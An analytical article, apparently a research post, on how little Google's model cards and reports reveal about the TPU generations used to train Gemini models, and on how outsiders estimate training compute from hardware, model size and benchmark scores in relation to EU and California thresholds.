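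The newsletter *Google challenges Nvidia* reports that about a week after launching its latest model, evidently Gemini 3 Pro, Google confirmed that the model "was fully trained on our custom TPUs". This goes a little further than "trained using" TPUs, which could also describe a model trained partly on GPUs. Google also told the newsletter that it was currently running the model only on TPUs. Like Pichai's similar claim about Gemini 2.0, the statement about training rules out other companies' chips but doesn't identify the TPU generation.

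### Where the references lead

Google has released many of its recent models as updates to earlier ones, and the hardware entries in their cards refer readers to the earlier models' cards. The longest chain of Google DeepMind model cards starts with *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, which refers readers to the card for 3.7 Flash. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) to the one for 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) to the one for 3 Flash. The chain ends at *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), whose own hardware entry repeats the standard passage with the model's name changed.

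The chain of references is shorter for the Pro models, but the result is the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for hardware.

The chain would be unreliable even if the card at the end named a chip. That card, for 3 Flash, supposedly describes the hardware used for 3.6 Flash, but it dates from 17 December 2025, according to the index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google gives 3.6 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so some of its training must have happened after Google last updated the card. If the card had named v5p, for example, Google could still have used Ironwood for the training it did in 2026.

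It is also unclear what Google means by calling one model "based on" another. Google could have continued training the older model, distilled a new one from it, or reused its design and data for a new run. If 3.8 Flash was made by repeatedly training an older model further, every chip used along the way contributed to its abilities, and pretraining an early model in that series may account for most of the computing.

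Google states in the Gemini 3 Pro model card that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so Google didn't continue training Gemini 2.5, which was trained on v5p. Gemini 2.5's training therefore doesn't show that any of Gemini 3 Pro's training was on v5p, though Google could still have used v5p for the new run.

Google's cards have become less specific about chips, as those for the robotics models show. In March 2025, the card for the first Gemini Robotics models listed TPU v4, v5p and v6e. In July 2026, on the card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote only that it had used TPUs and referred readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for details. That card only refers readers to 3 Flash.

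### The missing technical report

Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 were just as vague. Public information about the v5p pods comes from the June 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, not from any model card.

The technical report also came later than the models' first release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune on 17 April that Google had released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks after previewing the model publicly. The technical report followed on 17 June, less than three months after the preview. It identified the chip behind Gemini 2.5, so a prediction made in May that Google wouldn't do so would have been wrong.

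Gemini 3 Pro has been out for more than a year, and Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable report for it. There probably wasn't one at launch. The model's card cites several academic papers on the mixture-of-experts design, but the links on those citations lead to pages of the Gemini 2.5 report. Google would presumably have linked to a Gemini 3 report if it had one. The later cards refer readers to each other and to reports under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Those reports cover risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than how a model was built.

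Google could still publish a single report covering all these models. It promised in 2025 to publish one for each model family, and in September 2026 it still counted 3.8 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 family.

Google still publishes chip types and counts for its open models, most recently Gemma 4.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced the next Gemini generation on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that would roll out soon. Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October, the same date as its model card.

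Google DeepMind also published a long safety report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has about one page under the heading "Model Training". That page is in a chapter on safety and security mitigations, next to sections on safeguards and monitoring, so it is probably mainly about how Google trained the model to behave safely. A section like that is less likely than the infrastructure section of a technical report to give details of chips and pods.

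It is unclear which chip trained Gemini 4 Argon, and the model's release date is compatible with several generations. Google introduced the 8t, its eighth-generation training chip, about five months before announcing the model. Google could have used the 8t for some of the training, but Ironwood had been available for longer and would have been the safer choice for a long pretraining run. The 8tx system is less likely, because Google introduced it only in November.

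### Has Google connected its newest chips with Gemini?

Google has discussed these chips only in general terms. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, it describes how Google DeepMind's researchers work with the TPU engineers when they need a particular feature for "a model like Gemini". It then writes that "our models are trained on the newest TPU generations". Because the post is about Ironwood, a reader could easily conclude that Google trained the then-current Gemini model on that chip.

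The sentence doesn't establish this, because it names no model and refers to "generations" in the plural. It also isn't accurate for all of Google's models, since Gemini 2.5 and the 12B version of Gemma 4 are exceptions. The post does support the claim that Google was training some models on recent chips, and it would be surprising if none of that work was for Gemini.

Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units*, which presents the four eighth-generation systems, calls TPUs "the engine behind Gemini". Like Google Cloud's wording at the launch of v5p, this describes TPUs in general.

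Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and Google released it that November, so pretraining can't have finished before January and all the training was over by the release. Google very likely didn't use its eighth-generation TPUs, because it introduced them five months after the release. The remaining candidates include v5p and Trillium, which Google already had in large numbers, and Ironwood, which was new in 2025.

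We can't tell from the training data cutoff when in 2025 Google trained Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 has the same cutoff and was public by the spring, while Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. Ironwood is less likely if Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro early in the year, but a serious possibility if pretraining started in the summer. Google could also have pretrained the model on an older chip and used Ironwood for the reinforcement learning confirmed in the model card.

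### How much detail counts as disclosure?

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI developers on their openness in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. It asks narrow questions and awards a point only if the answer is specific enough. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored 0 on the question about the five largest sources of training data from its own products and services. The entry begins with the same general description of a "large-scale" pretraining dataset that Google uses on its model cards.

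The hardware passage has the same weakness as that answer. It is true and fills the space under the heading, but it contains almost no information about how Google built the model.

### What regulators can ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used for training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they don't have to publish it. The authorities must protect confidential business information. The Act's list of required information doesn't explicitly mention the type of chip.

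The Act has a separate list of what developers must give "downstream providers", the companies that build products on their models. It includes the model's architecture, its input and output formats and the ways it is distributed, but not training compute. The Gemini 3 Pro card has entries on all three, uses the phrase "downstream providers", and states that customers need no particular hardware or software to use the model. Google may have expanded the card partly with this second list in mind, which would explain why the card adds information on so many subjects but nothing new about training hardware.

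The Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training, which does not cover hardware. The Gemini 3 Pro card already includes a short account of this kind, with categories such as public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, user data and synthetic data.

Developers have further duties if a model's training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The Act presumes that such a model could pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission is to publish a list of these models. Being on the list wouldn't reveal a model's training compute, and the Commission can also include a model for other reasons.

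California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Google, must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to publish the amount of compute or identify the chips.

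Both thresholds count arithmetic operations, so they apply equally to a run of 10^26 operations on v4 or Ironwood. Details about the chips would help a regulator check a developer's total, which it could compare with the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The public has none of these figures for Gemini 3.

### Should Google publish more?

Google doesn't explain on the cards why it leaves out the chip generation, but competition is an obvious possible reason. A rival that knew the chip, the number of chips and the length of the run could estimate how much computing Google used. The rival could then compare that with the model's performance to judge how efficient Google's training methods were and how much it would have to spend to catch up.

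This is a reasonable argument for withholding chip counts and running times, but a weak one for withholding the TPU generation alone. Google sells access to its TPUs and publishes their specifications, so its rivals already know what each chip can do. Naming the chip would give them little more than a hint about Google's hardware plans.

Security is a better reason to keep the locations of training sites secret, because a finished model's weights are valuable and thieves or saboteurs would benefit from knowing which buildings hold them. But Google could disclose that it used several pods of a certain chip without saying where they were, as it did for Gemini 2.5.

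The case for publishing is that outsiders could check more of what developers tell them. Researchers could estimate whether a model is likely to exceed a legal threshold without relying on the developer's word. They could also tell whether better models come mainly from more computing or from better methods, which affects forecasts of how fast AI will improve. Before paying to use a chip, cloud customers could see whether Google relied on it for its own most important work.

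That last point gives Google a commercial reason to name a new chip when it can, as it did with Trillium and Gemini 2.0. Its silence about Ironwood might therefore mean that it trained Gemini 3 mostly on older hardware. But this inference is weak, because Google may have decided to reveal less about its closed models, whichever chips it used.

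## How is training compute estimated from these statements?

Outsiders estimate a model's training compute either from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. The estimates are fairly reliable for most Gemma models, but different reasonable assumptions about the same Gemini model can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Two formulas and a third method

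The first formula uses the hardware:

- Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

If peak speed is in FLOP/s and time is in seconds, the result is in FLOP. The formula includes utilization because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research group's database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%.

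The second formula counts the operations directly:

- Training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A dense model does about two operations per parameter to process one token, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, meaning those used for a given token. If training goes through the same data twice, each token counts twice.

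Epoch AI prefers the second formula when it has the necessary numbers, because the first usually requires a guess about utilization.

When Epoch AI can use neither formula, it infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, which actually took 1.0 × 10^24, and underestimated the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model by about a third.

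### Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B is a good model to start with, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives its size, its 14 trillion training tokens and its hardware. The second formula gives its training compute:

- 6 × 27 × 10^9 parameters × 14 × 10^12 tokens = about 2.27 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware formula then gives the length of the run, if we assume 40% utilization:

- 6,144 chips × 459 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = about 1.13 × 10^18 FLOP/s
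- 2.27 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.13 × 10^18 FLOP/s = about 2.0 million seconds, or 23 days

At 30% utilization the run would have taken 31 days, and at 50% it would have taken 19. The second calculation starts from the result of the first, so it doesn't confirm it. If Google published the length of the run, readers could combine the two formulas to calculate the utilization. A run of 40 days, for example, would mean the chips had averaged only 23% of their peak speed.

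The same method works for the other Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Days at 40% utilization | Days at 30–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.2 × 10^22 | 512 v5e | 3.4 | 2.8–4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.6 × 10^22 | 2,048 v5e | 6.9 | 5.5–9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 6,144 v4 | 15 | 12–20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 6,144 v5p | 23 | 19–31 |

Training the largest model took about 190 times as much compute as training the smallest, but only about seven times as long if utilization was the same.

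These totals are approximate. About 1.4 billion of the 27B model's parameters are embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and leaving them out would lower the estimate by 5%. The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, and including it would raise the estimate. That work increases with the length of the text, but Google limited it in Gemma 3 by having five of every six layers compare tokens only within a 1,024-token window. Both corrections are probably smaller than the uncertainty about utilization.

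The teacher model is a much larger omission. For each token, the teacher used about two operations per active parameter to supply the probabilities for Gemma 3 27B to imitate, while training takes six operations per parameter. A teacher with 81 billion active parameters would therefore have used as much compute to process the 14 trillion tokens as Gemma 3 27B used to learn from them. Google could have reduced this compute by saving the teacher's outputs and using them for several sizes of Gemma. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, though Google probably needed that model for other purposes anyway.

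Without a token count, the training compute of Gemma 4 31B has to be estimated from its hardware. At 40% utilization, its 10,240 Trillium chips could process about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. A two-week run would have covered about 24 trillion tokens and used about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run would have covered about 157 trillion tokens and used about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Gemini 2.5

For Gemini 2.5, Google has published neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens, so only the hardware formula is available. Two full v5p pods, the minimum if the run used whole pods, have 17,920 chips. With 40% utilization and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result is:

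- 17,920 chips × 459 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Ten pods would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Google has disclosed only some of the inputs:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | v5p | Disclosed |
| Chips per pod | 8,960 | Disclosed |
| Peak speed per chip | 459 teraFLOP/s | Disclosed for BF16, but use of BF16 is assumed |
| Number of pods | 2 or 10 | Google said "multiple"; ten is an arbitrary example |
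| Utilization | 40% | Assumed |
| Length of the run | 100 days | Assumed |

Changing all the assumed numbers at once makes the range much wider. Two pods running for 60 days at 30% utilization would give 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while ten pods running for 150 days at 50% would give 2.7 × 10^26. The second total is 21 times the first, and nothing Google has published rules out either.

The range still helps in judging whether Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the legal thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. At 40% utilization, two pods would pass 10^25 in about 35 days, so the model very likely exceeded the EU threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take two pods almost a year or seven pods about 100 days, so the hardware alone isn't enough to tell whether the model exceeded California's threshold.

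Accounting for lost time changes the estimate less. Useful new training steps took up about 89% of the Gemini 2.5 run. If the chips reached 40% utilization only during those steps, the two-pod estimate falls from 2.8 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Naming the wrong chip causes a larger error. If the 17,920 chips had been Trillium instead of v5p, the same calculation would give 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly double, because Trillium's peak speed is twice as high. This matters most for Gemini 2.0, since it is unclear how Google divided the training between Trillium and other chips, and an exact chip count without the chip type would still leave a factor of two unresolved. Someone who assumed two pods of Trillium, rather than the same number of chips, would make an even larger error in the other direction, because two Trillium pods have only 512 chips and would give 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

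The number format can cause a similar error. Google's announcement of v5p quotes a Salesforce researcher who planned to speed up training by using the chip's support for INT8, an 8-bit format. Chips typically do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit format, would be the wrong starting point for estimating the compute of a run that relied on INT8. Epoch AI counts each operation once regardless of format, so two runs with the same total may have taken quite different amounts of time on the same chips.

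### Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI estimates that Google used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It combined benchmark scores with a hardware calculation, which it set out in a public notebook.

Google had not given any chip counts, so those in the notebook reportedly came from the press and from analysts. SemiAnalysis claimed that Google could have used two groups of seven v4 pods, or 57,344 chips. The news outlet The Information reported that Google had amassed 77,000 v4 chips for the Gemini effort, which may have included chips for other Gemini models and for experiments. The notebook also used an assumed utilization of 40–60% and an assumed training run of one to six months.

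These assumptions allow a wide range of answers:

| v4 chips | Utilization | Length of run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,344 | 40% | 30 days | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 57,344 | 50% | 90 days | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| 77,000 | 60% | 180 days | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The middle row is close to the notebook's own central estimate from hardware, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate depends on the length of the training run, which nobody outside Google knew. A reader who checked the notebook found that its text gave a range of three to six months, while its code used one to six. Changing the code to three to six months raised the reader's central estimate to about 10^26 FLOP, an increase of more than half.

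Epoch AI labels its final figure "low-precision" but gives no numerical range in that list. Its database documentation uses three confidence levels with different names. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones, and 31 for "speculative" ones. If "low-precision" corresponds to "likely", the range for Ultra is 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

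Google's statements imply only that Ultra used at least 8,192 chips. At 40% utilization, that many v4 chips would take about 640 days to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is implausibly long. With 57,344 chips, it would take 92 days. Either Google used far more than the minimum, as the outside reports suggest, or Epoch AI's estimate is much too high.

The cost of training Ultra isn't a useful check on the compute estimate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware and energy for the final run cost $30 million. But Cottier works at Epoch AI, the paper uses Epoch's database, and one of its methods estimates chip-hours by dividing a compute estimate by the speed of the chips. If the compute estimate is wrong, a cost derived from it will be wrong too. The paper treats chip-hours as uncertain by a factor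 of 3.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast

The best-known early figure for Gemini's training compute was a forecast that SemiAnalysis published on 28 August 2023, more than three months before Google announced the model. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted that Google would exceed the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 by five times before the end of the year. They thought the infrastructure Google was building gave it a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2024.

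Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast of five times GPT-4 implies about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Ultra is roughly half that, or 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis itself reportedly placed Ultra at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on a chart in June 2024. Both later estimates put the released model below the forecast.

The forecast was not necessarily wrong. Patel and Nishball wrote about Google's pace of training, and they doubted whether Google would release everything it trained. They also said that Gemini's successor was already in training. Google could have been running jobs of that size at the end of 2023 without having finished one. The comparison depends on the GPT-4 figure, which Epoch AI also labels "low-precision".

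The forecast for 2024 would mean about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A 100-day run of that size at 40% utilization would need about 265,000 v5p chips (30 full pods) or 132,000 Trillium chips. Even the Trillium count is more than the 100,000 or so chips that Google said it could connect in one data-center network. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 but has published nothing that shows whether the model's training came close to this scale. Patel and Nishball based the forecast on what Google was building, but Google also uses its chips to train other models, run experiments and serve users, so it wouldn't put them all into one run.

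### The later Gemini models

Epoch AI has much less to say about the models after Ultra. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP appears to date from mid-2025 and has these Gemini entries:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis, or reason for having no estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
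| Gemini 2.0 Pro | None | Benchmark scores would probably give too high a figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | The benchmark method doesn't suit reasoning models |

Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 aren't in the list because Google hadn't released them when Epoch AI wrote it, so their absence isn't evidence that they were small.

Epoch AI gave no number for Gemini 2.0 Pro because training methods improve over time. A newer model can reach a given score with less compute, so curves based on older models overstate what it needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro spends extra compute on reasoning before it answers, which raises its scores in a way the curves don't account for. Epoch AI still lists both models as probably above 10^25, because they perform at least as well as 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of computing power.

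Matching 1.5 Pro's performance doesn't show that 2.0 Pro used as much compute if newer models need less for the same performance. The estimate for 1.5 Pro is also only 1.6 times the threshold, well within the benchmark method's average error. Google's resources are a better reason to believe that both models exceeded 10^25, and the minimum number of v5p chips also supports this for 2.5 Pro.

### Testing the benchmark method on a Google model

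Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can be far off. Google describes Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks. Assuming the two models used equal training compute would give Gemma 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for 1.5 Pro. But Gemma's training compute is known quite well, and the formula gives 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh as much.

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma 3 27B beats Gemini 1.5 Pro by 89.0% to 86.5% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but loses by 10.0% to 24.9% on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. Google had focused part of Gemma's post-training on mathematics, and small models can't store as many facts. An estimate of Gemma's training compute based mainly on mathematics tests would therefore be much too high, while one based on factual tests would be lower. Taking the median over many benchmarks,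 as Epoch AI does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A comparison with a model whose compute is better known gives a similar result. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary score of 1338, higher than the 1269 of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates from the Llama model's size and amount of training data that it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 17 times as much as Gemma.

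Distillation probably explains part of the difference. Gemma learned from a teacher model whose compute isn't counted in Gemma's total, so Gemma's scores partly reflect the teacher's training. Google also distilled the Flash models of the 1.5 and 2.5 generations, so benchmark-based estimates of their training compute would probably be too high as well. Those estimates might be closer to the combined compute of student and teacher, but the method wasn't designed to measure that.

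### What belongs in the total

Some estimates differ because people count different things. Epoch AI's database includes the pretraining of any earlier model that a new one builds on in training compute, but lists fine-tuning in a separate column. Under California's law, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold. Epoch's rules don't cover how to treat a teacher model.

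The difference used to be small for most models because pretraining took nearly all the compute, but it has become more important as reinforcement learning has grown. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If the model learns once from everything it generates, the total is 8 × active parameters × tokens, a third more per token than in pretraining. The model may also generate many answers that Google never uses for learning. Google hasn't published how much compute reinforcement learning took for Gemini 2.5, so the estimate of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for two pods covers only the pretraining run.

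It is risky to estimate the training compute of Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 by assuming that compute grows by a fixed factor with each generation, because a new model doesn't necessarily need more pretraining than the one before. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. Google could have made a similar choice with any Gemini model since 2.0.

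Failed runs and experiments don't count toward the compute of the final run, but they add to the cost of developing the model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that this work, together with fine-tuning and evaluation, brings total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence comes from a few models whose developers disclosed more than Google does. The developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 63% of their compute on smaller models, and the team behind Meta's OPT-175B put the model's total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run.

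If the final training run of Gemini 2.5 used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, its whole development would have taken about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the median factor. The real factor could be much larger. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. That ratio of ten covers all of the company's research rather than the work behind one model, and Google may divide its spending differently.

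This is also why the size of Google's chip fleet is a poor basis for estimating the compute used in a single run. If a company uses only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, an estimate that assumes it uses all of it will be ten times too high.

### Are public estimates too high?

Outsiders can rarely check estimates of this kind, but in December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave them a way to do so. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less", as quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. According to the same post, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes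 post-training, so pretraining alone took even less.

One of the people who had overestimated Claude replied to the post and explained what might have gone wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial pretraining of its Opus 4 models, which he assumed had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After Anthropic's statement, he thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each were more likely. The formula shows how much this changes:

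- 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = about 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The parameter count appears twice because Nesov assumed that larger models train on proportionally more data. Reducing the parameter count by about 30% therefore halves the compute estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimate again. Nesov's new numbers are also guesses, chosen to fit what Anthropic had disclosed.

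Anthropic's statement doesn't show that every estimate was too high. It covers models from 2026, so it doesn't apply to Epoch AI's "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That agrees with what Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, who reported that the model used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). But Epoch AI had used Anthropic's comments on the cost to make its estimate, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

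There is good reason to suspect a similar bias in estimates for Google, because outsiders use the same methods for both companies, and progress in training methods makes benchmark-based estimates too high for any developer that benefits from it. The published figures for Ultra also fell over time. SemiAnalysis's forecast implied about 10^26 FLOP, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus reportedly gave Epoch AI's estimate as 9 × 10^25 in February 2024, and Epoch AI later listed 5.0 × 10^25. The true figure is unknown, so the decline shows that analysts changed their minds but not that the latest estimate is closer.

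But Anthropic may be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company can't see other developers' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). If McCandlish is right, Google would need more compute than Anthropic to train an equally capable model, and estimates based on ability would be less inflated for Gemini than for Claude. Google may also have had less reason to economize on compute, since it designs its own chips and has a very large number of them. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing efficient.

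The bias is most likely when estimates for recent Gemini models are based on benchmark scores or on the total number of chips Google owns. The two-pod estimate for Gemini 2.5 instead starts from the fewest whole pods that fit Google's statement. It could be too high if the run was much shorter than 100 days, or too low if Google used more than two pods. Anthropic's experience with Claude is therefore no reason to reduce that estimate.
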